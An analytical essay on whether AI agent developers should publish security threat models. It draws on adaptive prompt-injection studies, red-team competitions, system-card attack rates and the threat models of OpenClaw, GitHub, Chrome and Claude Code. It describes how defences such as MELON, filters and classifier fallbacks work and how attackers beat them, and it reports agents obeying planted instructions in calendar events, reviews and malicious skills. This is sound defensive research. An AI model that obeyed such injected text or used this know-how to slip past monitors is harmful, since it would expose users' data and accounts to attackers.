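Chromium's practice shows that the safety of disclosing flaws depends heavily on updates. The project keeps serious bugs hidden until it has fixed them, then makes them public within about 14 weeks of the fix. It also warns people not to visit untrusted websites with Chrome for Testing, a version that does not update itself, because published fixes make old flaws easier to exploit. An agent that runs on the customer's computer has the same weakness until the customer installs the update, but a hosted agent does not. A fast update doesn't help either kind of agent much if the developer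 has no complete fix, as with many prompt injections.

Bounties are less evenly spread. Google can extend Chrome's existing programme to AI, and Chromium already accepts reports of planted text that makes Chrome's AI features take harmful actions. A start-up may have no money for rewards and nobody to read the reports. It would lose some of the benefit of publishing a threat model, because fewer researchers would look for gaps, though a clear list of exclusions would spare it some of the reports it can't handle.

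Chromium and much of Android are open source, so their threat models reveal less new information than a closed agent's would. Windows is the better comparison for most agents because its code is closed. Microsoft nevertheless publishes a list of more than a dozen defences whose failure it does not promise to fix, which is the kind of information a cautious agent developer would want to withhold. Microsoft has had since 2018 to see whether the list helps attackers, and it has kept the list public. It has revised the criteria four times, most recently in October 2024, when it added new boundaries to the ones it promises to defend.

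## Tests of attackers who know an agent's defences

The histories of certified chips, browsers and operating systems show little harm from publication, but they can't show how much effort publishing a defence saves attackers. Experiments can give a better estimate, because researchers control what the attackers know. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They ran the same attack on one of the defences with and without knowledge of how that defence worked.

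### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Some of the 12 defences add instructions that remind the model what the user asked for. Others train the model on known attacks, screen text with a separate filter, or run a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most target prompt injection, and a few target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. The defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured with a fixed list of old attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

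MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed against 5% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed against 0% of the fixed attacks and 71% of the adaptive ones. But PIGuard also blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

An adaptive attacker may have no inside knowledge of the defence. In most of the agent tests, a program used a language model to write an attack, tried it, and revised it based on the agent's response, up to 800 times per scenario. The program learned about the defence mainly by testing attacks against it, although in the filter tests it also received the filter's confidence score, which real attackers seldom get. When it succeeded, it usually did so quickly, with a median of 13 to 110 tries before the first success, depending on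 the model and the defence.

Nasr and colleagues gave more information to another attacker, a model that learned by trial and error. It received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and it succeeded at least 98% of the time against three of the four defences it faced. The researchers did not report results for this attacker without the methods section, so it is unclear how much that information helped.

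The direct comparison involves MELON, one of the defences with a hidden test. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction for that action probably came from the content it was reading. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON. When given MELON's full paper and implementation, it succeeded in 95%, or about 15 more scenarios in a set of 80.

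This is the best available estimate of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker, but it comes from one defence on one model. Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so luck may explain part of the gap. MELON also depends on secrecy more than most defences do, and the informed attacker had its full implementation, so a general description of an ordinary defence should help an attacker less.

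Human contestants in the same study also struggled against MELON when they didn't know about it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Most of the other defences in the contest had no such effect, and attacks on some models succeeded more often with a defence than without one, perhaps because contestants had practised on the undefended version. These results support withholding the details of hidden tests, as developers would with alert thresholds, but give little reason to hide the other kinds of defence.

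Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted content, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. If an email agent has already decided to read the inbox and write a summary, a planted message can't add a step that sends mail, even if the attacker knows the plan is fixed. But such an agent can do fewer jobs, since many tasks depend on what the messages contain.

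### What competition entrants knew

The largest recent test of agents is a public competition run by Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it.

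The two studies gave their attackers different information.

| Attackers | What they knew | What they weren't told | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program (Nasr and colleagues) | The goal, the agent's responses and, for filters, a score | How the defence worked, in the first MELON test | 76% of scenarios against MELON |
| The same program, informed | All of the above, plus MELON's paper and implementation | Nothing relevant | 95% of scenarios against MELON |
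| Human contestants (Nasr and colleagues) | The user's task, the attacker's task and a live view of the agent's actions | The model's name, and whether any defence was present | At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios |
| Human entrants (Dziemian and colleagues) | The whole conversation and the exact action to trigger | The model's name and the full definitions of its tools | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

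The percentages are calculated differently. A scenario counts as broken after one success in hundreds of tries, whereas the competition figures divide successes by all attempts, including beginners'. The search program broke 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted.

Not knowing the model's name seems to have been a small handicap in the competition, because attacks often worked on several models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and try it on another whose name the developer keeps secret. Transferring attacks from a weaker model to a more resistant one is harder, and none of the selected attacks that had worked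 on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers rarely see the conversation and would first have to find out which tools an agent has. Attackers would learn some of this from a published threat model, for example that the agent can send mail, but not the text of a particular user's conversation.

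### Success by number of attempts

System cards now show what attackers can achieve without studying the target. Anthropic's card of September 2026 reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people wrote against other models in competitions. Replaying them is roughly equivalent to a criminal copying attacks from a forum. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

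| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

At these low rates, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.4% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 5.8% of the time, not far above the reported 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues saw a similar pattern over thousands of attempts, with successes rising roughly in a straight line against every model, including the most resistant.

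OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's comparison puts Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% and most other rivals between 24% and 53%. The companies tested with different safeguards switched on, so small differences between their results mean little. Publishing results by number of attempts is a recent practice. When VentureBeat (2026) compared four developers before these cards came out, only Anthropic did so.

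Models have become much harder to attack in this way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts. When the organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks, the success rate against most models was close to 100% within ten tries. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

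In Anthropic's other tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario on newer models. Against Fable 5.1, it broke 31 of the 40 scenarios, and 9% of its attempts succeeded. A version with longer and more varied training broke 38, and 57% of its attempts succeeded. Detectors that look for injected instructions reduced that success rate to 13%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios. Nobody had given the stronger attacker a description of the defences, so its improvement came from the extra training.

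Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and each failed attempt may expose them. Attackers would learn a little about the deployment from a published threat model, but it wouldn't let them practise on the exact scenario or make failed attempts any safer.

In the same card, Anthropic discloses that when a filter for cyberattack material blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In tests without detectors, the stronger attacker succeeded only through the older model, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A cautious developer might have kept this private because attackers might find it useful, but it would also be useful to a company deciding whether to let the agent work on security software.

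### The Claude Code source exposure

On March 31, 2026, outsiders gained access to the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets programmers trace a finished program back to its original code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone could use it to recover nearly 2,000 files with more than 512,000 lines. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file, and people copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error ..." and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

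The code revealed the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic it uses to carry out actions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also contained the model's standing instructions and switches for unreleased features (Expert Insights, *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake*, 2026). A published threat model would contain a small part of this, edited and described in general terms.

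News coverage from the week of the leak establishes only what became public, and it came too early to show who used the code later. If attackers had gained little even from the full source, that would be strong evidence that publishing a threat model is safe. An unconfirmed summary, SentiSense's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source Code via npm Packaging Error*, says that attackers then published malicious packages with names resembling Claude Code's internal ones. If so, the useful information was a list of internal names, which a developer would remove from a threat model before publishing it.

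Even a complete list of later attacks would not settle how much the exposure contributed, for several reasons:

- **There is no clean period before it.** BeyondMachines reports that an earlier version of the package had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* also counts the March exposure as the second. Customers also had the finished program on their own computers, where a patient attacker could study it.
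- **Other things changed at the same time.** The leak attracted researchers who might not otherwise have looked at Claude Code, so reports of flaws could rise even if the code itself helped nobody. AI tools for finding flaws were also improving.
- **Other attacks happened that day.** SentiSense describes malicious code in a software library that reached some Claude Code users on the morning of the leak. Anyone counting incidents would have to separate its victims from those of the source exposure.
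- **Flaws rarely show how someone found them.** A researcher who reports that the agent skips a confirmation may have read the code or simply used the product.

A comparison with rival coding agents over the same months would help account for the effect of AI tools, which affected all of them, but not for the effect of the extra attention. People who report flaws could provide better evidence by explaining which part of the leaked code they used and whether they could have found the flaw without it.

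### How much knowledge could add

Publication can do less additional harm when attackers already succeed often without inside knowledge. If an uninformed attacker breaks 76% of scenarios, complete knowledge of the defences can add at most 24 percentage points. Many of the agents tested in 2025 were similarly vulnerable. For them, the fear of helping attackers was hard to justify, because an attacker who could succeed after a few dozen tries had little need to read about the defences.

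This argument is weaker for the best recent models. If 15 copied attacks succeed only 1% of the time, knowledge of the defences could help far more. The attacker with long practice on the same scenarios shows that high success rates are still possible, but most criminals don't have such an attacker or a copy of the scenario. Inside knowledge could therefore become more valuable as agents become harder to break by trial and error, so developers shouldn't rely on results from 2025 to dismiss the risk.

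The competitions also didn't test one way in which a threat model might help attackers. Every entrant knew from the start which harmful action to aim for, whereas a real attacker has to work out what the agent can do and which actions it takes without asking. A threat model would shorten that stage, but the studies can't show by how much because no entrant had to go through it. Entrants already had this information, yet they still failed in more than nine out of ten attempts on every model in Gray Swan's 2026 competition.

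### The missing experiment

In a direct test, comparable teams would attack the same agent, some with its threat model and some without. Suppose the target is an email agent with its usual defences, and the goal is to make it send a private document to an outsider. Every team gets an account, the ordinary product documentation and 24 working hours. A random half also gets the edited threat model, while the others get a security brochure of the same length so that both groups spend time reading. The organisers record how long each team takes to first succeed and how many accounts it loses to detection.

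The organisers should balance skill when they randomly assign teams to groups, because a few people produced a large share of the successes in Gray Swan's competition. They could rank teams on a practice task, pair those with similar scores and randomly assign one of each pair to each group. They would also have to keep the agent's version fixed and stop teams from sharing attacks until the test ends.

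The number of teams depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the typical team needs 12 hours without the threat model and 8 hours with it. If a team's chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, the threat model raises that chance by a factor of 1.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a standard approximation for comparing times gives the required number of successes:

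$$\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 1.5)^2}\approx 191$$

Within 24 hours, 75% of the teams without the threat model and 87.5% of those with it should succeed, or about 81% overall. The experiment would therefore need about 236 teams, 118 in each group. That is a large number, but feasible if most teams have one member, since Gray Swan attracted 464 entrants with $40,000 in prizes. Detecting a time saving of only 10% would take about 2,800 successes, so finding no difference among 236 teams would not rule out a small benefit to attackers.

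A developer could first run a cheaper version with two equal groups of automated attackers, putting the threat model in the instructions of only one group. A third group could receive the unedited internal document, to show how much protection the editing provides. The results would apply only to that agent and that document, and human attackers might use the information differently. But the developer would learn before publication whether a particular paragraph makes its agent easier to attack.

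## What developers of AI agents publish now

Most agent developers publish little about security. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Thirteen of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but the survey found safety tests of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the survey found published security incidents or concerns for five agents and documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities for two of those.

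These counts cover test results and incidents, not threat models, and a developer can publish one without the other. Anthropic reports how often prompt injections succeed against its models, but its security page for Claude Code doesn't rank threats. GitHub describes the attackers and defences for one of its agents in detail but doesn't report how often attacks succeed. The two most complete threat models, from OpenClaw and GitHub, appeared in 2026, so a survey of 2025 could not include them.

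### Five products compared

The table compares what the developers of five agents have published. "Implied" means the developer relies on an assumption without stating it as one.

| | OpenClaw | GitHub Agentic Workflows | GitHub Copilot coding agent | Chrome's agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | Credentials, conversations, the user's computer | Secrets and repository contents | Repository data and access tokens | Data and accounts on websites where the user is logged in | Code, files and credentials |
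| **Attackers** | Message senders, authors of web content, publishers of add-ons | Anyone who takes over an untrusted component | People who hide instructions in issues or files | Authors of malicious pages, embedded content and reviews | Anyone who inserts malicious text |
| **Assumptions** | People who share an installation trust each other | The hardware, the operating system's core and three privileged containers are sound | People with write access are trustworthy (implied) | Web content can hijack the planning model | Users connect only MCP servers they trust (implied) |
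| **Threats** | 22, of which 13 have a rank | Four kinds of misuse | Three classes of risk | Mainly prompt injection | Prompt injection and some specific risks, unranked |
| **Defences** | Listed for each threat | Three layers | Six rules | Several layers | A long list, partly dependent on settings |
| **Exclusions** | In separate documents | Attacks on hardware and cryptography, side channels, covert channels | None listed | None listed | None listed |
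| **Residual risks** | A rating for each threat | What can go wrong at each layer | MCP traffic bypasses the firewall | Detection can miss attacks, and the first version is simpler than the design | Approved commands can write outside the project folder |
| **Version and date** | 1.0-draft, undated | Blog post of March 9, 2026, and a documentation page | Blog post, no version | December 8, 2025, no version | Documentation page, no version |

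None of these documents has both a version number and a date, so readers can't be sure which version of the product they describe. Many also don't list exclusions, although the records of Chrome and Windows suggest that exclusions are among the most useful parts of a threat model.

OpenAI spreads similar information over several documents, including its posts about prompt injection and its system cards, so a buyer has to piece it together.

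### OpenClaw's threat model

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own devices and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The agent can run commands, change files and send messages in the user's name. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub.

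OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* begins with a diagram of five trust boundaries:

- **Channel access.** A program called the gateway checks who may talk to the agent.
- **Session isolation.** The gateway keeps conversations apart and limits the tools each agent can use.
- **Tool execution.** Commands run in a sandbox, which separates them from the rest of the computer, or need approval.
- **External content.** OpenClaw wraps web pages and emails in tags, with a security notice for the model.
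- **Supply chain.** ClawHub screens skills before people install them.

The external-content boundary looks weakest, because the tags and the notice are just more text for the model to read. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (February 2026) rated the residual risk from planted instructions as high for this reason.

The maintainers sort 22 threats using ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research non-profit. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in, keeping access or stealing data. Each of the maintainers' entries describes the attacker's route, the affected parts, the current defences, the residual risk and possible improvements. For stolen login tokens, the February entry listed file permissions as the only defence and rated the residual risk high because OpenClaw stored the tokens in plain text. A user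 who reads this can, for example, keep valuable accounts away from the agent.

A risk matrix rates 13 of the threats by likelihood and impact. Direct prompt injection, malicious skills and credential theft by skills have top priority. But the overall risk levels don't follow consistently from likelihood and impact. Credential theft by a skill and unauthorised command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet the maintainers call the theft a critical risk and the command execution only a high one. The matrix shows what worries the maintainers most, but it isn't a reliable calculation of risk.

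The maintainers also describe three attack chains:

- An attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past moderation and uses it to harvest credentials.
- Injected text gets past the approval step and runs commands on the user's computer.
- A poisoned web page makes the agent send data to the attacker.

The chains partly make up for a weakness in the matrix, which gives evading moderation the lowest of the three priorities even though the skill-based chain depends on it.

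OpenClaw acknowledges security gaps in its marketplace. Its pattern scanner can miss new ways of disguising code, two other checks work only if the operator has switched them on, and an installed skill runs with all the agent's privileges.

Since February, the maintainers have added VirusTotal scanning and an AI review of each skill, and in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* they lowered their rating of the residual risk of malicious skills from critical to high. But a sandbox for skills, an urgent recommendation in February, was still on the list of immediate tasks in November. Outsiders can see this delay by comparing versions of the threat model, which they could not do if it were private. Such delays would be easier to notice if the maintainers dated each version and changed the version number.

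### OpenClaw's exclusions

The February threat model stated that nothing was explicitly out of scope. The update that added it to OpenClaw's code on February 8 also revised the project's *Security Policy* (2026), which excluded prompt injection, exposure to the public internet and any use that the documentation advised against. The two documents are compatible if the threat model covers the threats the maintainers study and the policy defines which security reports they accept. But someone who read only the threat model would have expected the maintainers to treat a successful prompt injection as a flaw. The current threat model refers readers to the security policy to see which reports are in scope.

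OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that attackers can manipulate the language model, so it counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it gets past a login check, a tool policy, a sandbox or a similar barrier. It also assumes that everyone who shares a gateway trusts the others. Installing a plugin means trusting it, and a longer edition of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excludes reports that only show an installed plugin misusing its privileges.

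These rules are reasonable for a personal assistant, but one conflicts with the threat model's diagram, which shows session isolation as a trust boundary. Under the trust model, an agent outside a sandbox can by default read other users' conversations on the same gateway. In Microsoft's terms, session isolation is an extra defence, not a boundary. A consultancy that relied on the diagram might let two rival clients' agents share a gateway.

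The documents also seem to conflict on where commands run. The threat model lists a Docker sandbox as the default, but the trust model, as of September 2026, allowed the agent to run commands directly on the user's computer without asking. Unless the default changed by November, one of the documents is wrong on a point most users would want to know.

OpenClaw has no budget for bug bounties. It asks people who report flaws to also propose fixes, partly to filter out what it calls scanner noise. This suits a volunteer project, although it may discourage researchers who can find a flaw but not fix it.

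### GitHub's assumption that the agent will misbehave

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, a service for automated tasks such as testing new code. The parts of an Actions task normally trust each other, so a hijacked agent could read passwords that belong to another part. GitHub therefore assumes in *Under the hood* that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't" and will misuse its communication channels.

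GitHub keeps secrets away from the agent to limit what it can read. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. A separate proxy holds the login token for the agent's language model and passes on the agent's requests. Another container, the MCP gateway, starts the MCP servers and keeps their credentials.

GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the repository. The agent can propose a comment or a code change, but the proposal waits in a buffer until the agent has finished. Software then checks whether the workflow's author allowed that type of change, whether the agent has proposed too many, and whether the text contains secrets or unwanted links. A separate job, which has write permission, publishes whatever passes.

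If a stranger opens an issue with hidden text telling the agent to post the company's access token in a comment, the agent may try to obey, but it doesn't have the token. If it finds another password in the files and puts it in a comment, the filter may catch the comment before outsiders can read it. An attack could still succeed by making the agent write something false that breaks none of the rules. GitHub acknowledges that agents can misuse tools and data in unintended ways, so it logs activity at every boundary to help investigators afterwards.

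GitHub's *Security Architecture* presents the same design more formally, dividing the defences into three layers. The lowest isolates components from each other, the middle determines which components exist and what privileges they have, and the top controls what they may do at each stage. GitHub describes the mistakes or flaws that could defeat each layer. If the lowest layer fails, for example, the protections above it may fail too. An integrator can use this to decide where to add checks.

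One of GitHub's defences is a second AI agent that checks the first agent's proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code before the system publishes them. An attacker may have influenced the text it reads, so a prompt injection might fool it as well. GitHub limits the damage by giving the second agent no write access, but does not report how often it misses an attack.

GitHub has also published a shorter threat model for its Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks that people assign to it. The threat model covers the risks of leaked data, unclear responsibility for the agent's actions, and prompt injection. GitHub tries to strip invisible text from an issue before the agent reads it, and the agent ignores comments from people without write access to the repository. The agent can propose code in a pull request but can't commit directly to the default branch, and a person has to start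 the automated tests.

The Copilot post also discloses that MCP traffic automatically bypasses the agent's firewall, a compromise GitHub made for convenience. A company that connects an MCP server therefore can't rely on the firewall to stop data from leaving through that server. In Agentic Workflows, MCP traffic goes through the trusted gateway. A buyer choosing between the two products would learn more from this difference than from an assurance that both are secure, if Copilot's design hasn't changed since the post.

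### Google's white paper and Chrome's agent

The white paper that Shostack read as a high-level threat model is *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive (2025). They argue that ordinary software rules alone can't secure a versatile agent because they lack context, and that the model's own judgement isn't enough either because attackers can manipulate it. They propose three principles: an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, its powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe its actions and plans.

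On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack says that Google's paper has the main components of a threat model, though Google doesn't call it one. He jokes that limiting an agent's powers is an obvious idea, then observes that nobody seems to have stated it for MCP, where developers have to work out much of the authentication themselves. He also suggests using the paper as a template to which developers can add threats and defences specific to their own agents.

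Buyers can't learn from a template which defences a product has, but *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) provides much of that detail for Chrome's browser agent. Parker, of the Chrome security team, names prompt injection from web content as the main new threat. An unrestricted agent could undo the protection of Site Isolation by carrying data from one site to another.

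Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a fake review on the shop's page tells it to open the user's bank account. The planning model reads the review and may fall for it. Chrome then has several chances to stop the attack:

- A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's request. It doesn't see the raw page, so the review can't address it directly.
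- A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task, and a bank is not relevant to buying a T-shirt.
- Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a banking site, based on a fixed list of sensitive sites.
- A classifier scans each page for prompt injection, although Parker concedes that it can't catch everything.

These defences are less useful against an attack that stays within the task, such as a review that persuades the agent to choose an overpriced shirt. Chrome should still ask the user before buying it, but Parker is suitably cautious and writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

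Parker also separates the design from what Google had built. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version had only the second list. Parker needed only one sentence to make this distinction between intention and product, which Mavaddat worried readers would miss. Google has automated tests that measure how often attacks succeed, but the post gives no results. Google also offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who show that they can break the security boundaries.

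### Claude Code's security page

Anthropic's page on Claude Code's defences gives more practical detail than most developers publish, but readers have to infer the threats from the defences. The page doesn't rank threats or list what it excludes, and it describes attackers only as people who insert malicious text.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains the limits of individual protections well. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder, but a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. A rule that blocks a command matches only the text of that command, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox for stronger control of network access. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server.

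The main difficulty is that several of the safeguards against prompt injection apply in Manual mode, while Claude Code's interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. In auto mode, a classifier model, instead of the user, reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Someone skimming the page could easily think that Claude Code will ask before every sensitive action. A threat model organised by mode would prevent this mistake, and could give the classifier's error rate next to the description of what it does.

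### Did OpenClaw's threat model help attackers?

OpenClaw is a good case for studying how much a published threat model helps attackers, because criminals target it heavily and its first threat model was unusually frank. The February version listed the patterns that ClawHub's filter searched for, including words such as "malware" and "stealer". It also described the filter as easy to bypass and explained that it checked a skill's name, description and file paths but not its code. An editor should have removed the patterns before publication, and the main page of the current version no longer has them. OpenClaw defended publishing in general by arguing that attackers already knew the techniques from papers, blogs and talks.

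The order of events supports this defence. MITRE (2026) investigated four researcher findings from January and early February, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) dates the first large criminal campaign, ClawHavoc, to the same weeks. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, examined 314 skills from one user who was spreading malware.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 25 | A researcher reports hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet |
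| January 26 | Researchers demonstrate an attack through a poisoned skill |
| February 1 | Koi Security discloses ClawHavoc, and a researcher reports a way to take over a computer with one click on a link |
| February 2 | VirusTotal publishes its findings |
| February 3 | HiddenLayer's researchers show that a web page can take lasting control of the agent |
| February 4 | Date on the draft threat model |
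| February 5 | Analysts attribute at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts |
| February 8 | OpenClaw adds the threat model to its public code |
| February 9 | Date on MITRE's investigation |
| June 25 | TechRadar reports more malicious skills on ClawHub |
| November 10 | Help Net Security reports over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills |

The draft may have become public slightly before February 8, since OpenClaw (2026) created a repository for it on February 6. But ClawHavoc was already under way by then. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal around February 7, it still promised a threat model "in the coming days".

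The ClawHavoc attackers did not need a published threat model. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi Security's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their download counts, and the skills then stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The first attack chain in OpenClaw's threat model describes much the same sequence, so the maintainers were probably recording what criminals had already done.

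The later campaigns are harder to judge. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported skills that included two programs for stealing data from Macs, and *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a larger number in November. Both involve the method that ClawHavoc used before the threat model existed. Nothing in their timing or method ties them to the threat model, but some attackers may still have read it and saved a little time.

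An attack's similarity to a listed threat would also be weak evidence that the attackers got the idea from the threat model. OpenClaw's February threat model warned that attackers might push a malicious update to a popular skill. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who cloned AI skills and added malicious code later. TechRadar calls this a new form of a classic attack on software suppliers, so the attackers could have learned it from many places other than OpenClaw.

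Claude Code is a rough comparison, since Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent threat model for it. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that Claude Code users have faced a similar campaign since July. One fake skill was still on a public marketplace after passing three security scans. Attackers evidently don't need a published threat model to try this, but the comparison can't show whether having one makes them more successful.

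The published filter patterns are the most likely to give attackers real help, because they show which words to leave out of a skill's description. But the filter had already let in more than a thousand malicious skills, and OpenClaw added stronger scanning at about the time it published the patterns. The new scanners have weaknesses that anyone can find by submitting skills. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 submissions, in which over 80% of the skills flagged as malicious had passed two of the three scanners.

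OpenClaw's code is public, so withholding its threat model would also have hidden little. The Cloud Security Alliance has published its own threat model of the agent, which names the source files involved in each threat. OpenClaw's example is therefore only weak evidence that publishing is safe for a company with private code.

Researchers could test whether attackers used the patterns by comparing malicious skills from before and after February 8. If attackers did, the listed words should have become rarer in the skills' names and descriptions, while similar unlisted words should have stayed about as common. Comparing the two sets of words would help separate the effect of publication from that of the new scanners, which arrived in the same week. It would not show whether attackers found the patterns in the threat model or in the code.

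## Security reports rejected as outside the threat model

Developers reveal parts of their threat models when they reject a security report because the attack it describes is outside the threat model. This can be a sound reason, since no product can defend against everything. But a researcher who reports a flaw in an AI agent often has no complete threat model to check that reason against, whereas someone who reports a flaw in Chrome does.

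Five disputes over such rejections became public between August 2025 and July 2026. They are a poor sample of how developers treat reports, because a rejection usually becomes public only if the researcher disagrees with it and publishes. They can't be used to estimate how often developers reject reports or how often those rejections are justified. All five rejections came from two developers, Anthropic and Cursor, and the developers' responses are known mostly from the researchers whose reports they rejected. Four of the five reports came from companies that sell security products and benefit when a finding sounds alarming, so their severity claims call for caution, though developers eventually fixed some of the flaws.

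### Cursor and macOS permissions

On a Mac, each application needs the user's permission to read protected folders, through a system called Transparency, Consent, and Control. In August 2025, the Polish security response team CERT Polska (2025) published an advisory on six Mac applications that let other programs use their permissions. One was Cursor, the subject of Mazurek's report. If a user had given Cursor access to a protected folder, malware already on the computer could read that folder through Cursor without a new request. For any other protected folder, macOS would still ask the user, but the request would name Cursor, which might persuade the user to agree.

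Cursor's developers declined to fix the flaw because their threat model, which they had not published, excluded attackers who already have access to the computer. Chrome's threat model also excludes local attackers, because they can remove the browser's checks. That reasoning is weaker for Cursor's flaw, because the Mac's permission system is partly meant to restrict programs already running as the user.

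Most of the other developers took the problem seriously. Nozbe had the same faulty setting as Cursor and corrected it, and GIMP, MacVim and Invoice Ninja fixed related flaws. The makers of Mosh-Pro never replied. Cursor's decision was still defensible, because an attacker must already have some access to the computer, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9190* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw as only medium in severity.

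### Strangers' text from trusted services

Two disputes in February 2026 concerned text that reaches an agent through an MCP server. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that people install from Anthropic's marketplace with one click. They run outside any sandbox, with full privileges on the computer. In LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a researcher asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". Claude followed instructions it found in an event and used a different extension to run code on the computer. LayerX wanted a boundary between low-risk connections, such as a calendar, and high-risk ones that can run commands.

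Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reported Anthropic's reply that the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic argued that users choose which servers to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has allowed these tools to run without prompts. LayerX leaves out this condition, which makes its researcher's severity score of 10 out of 10 look too high.

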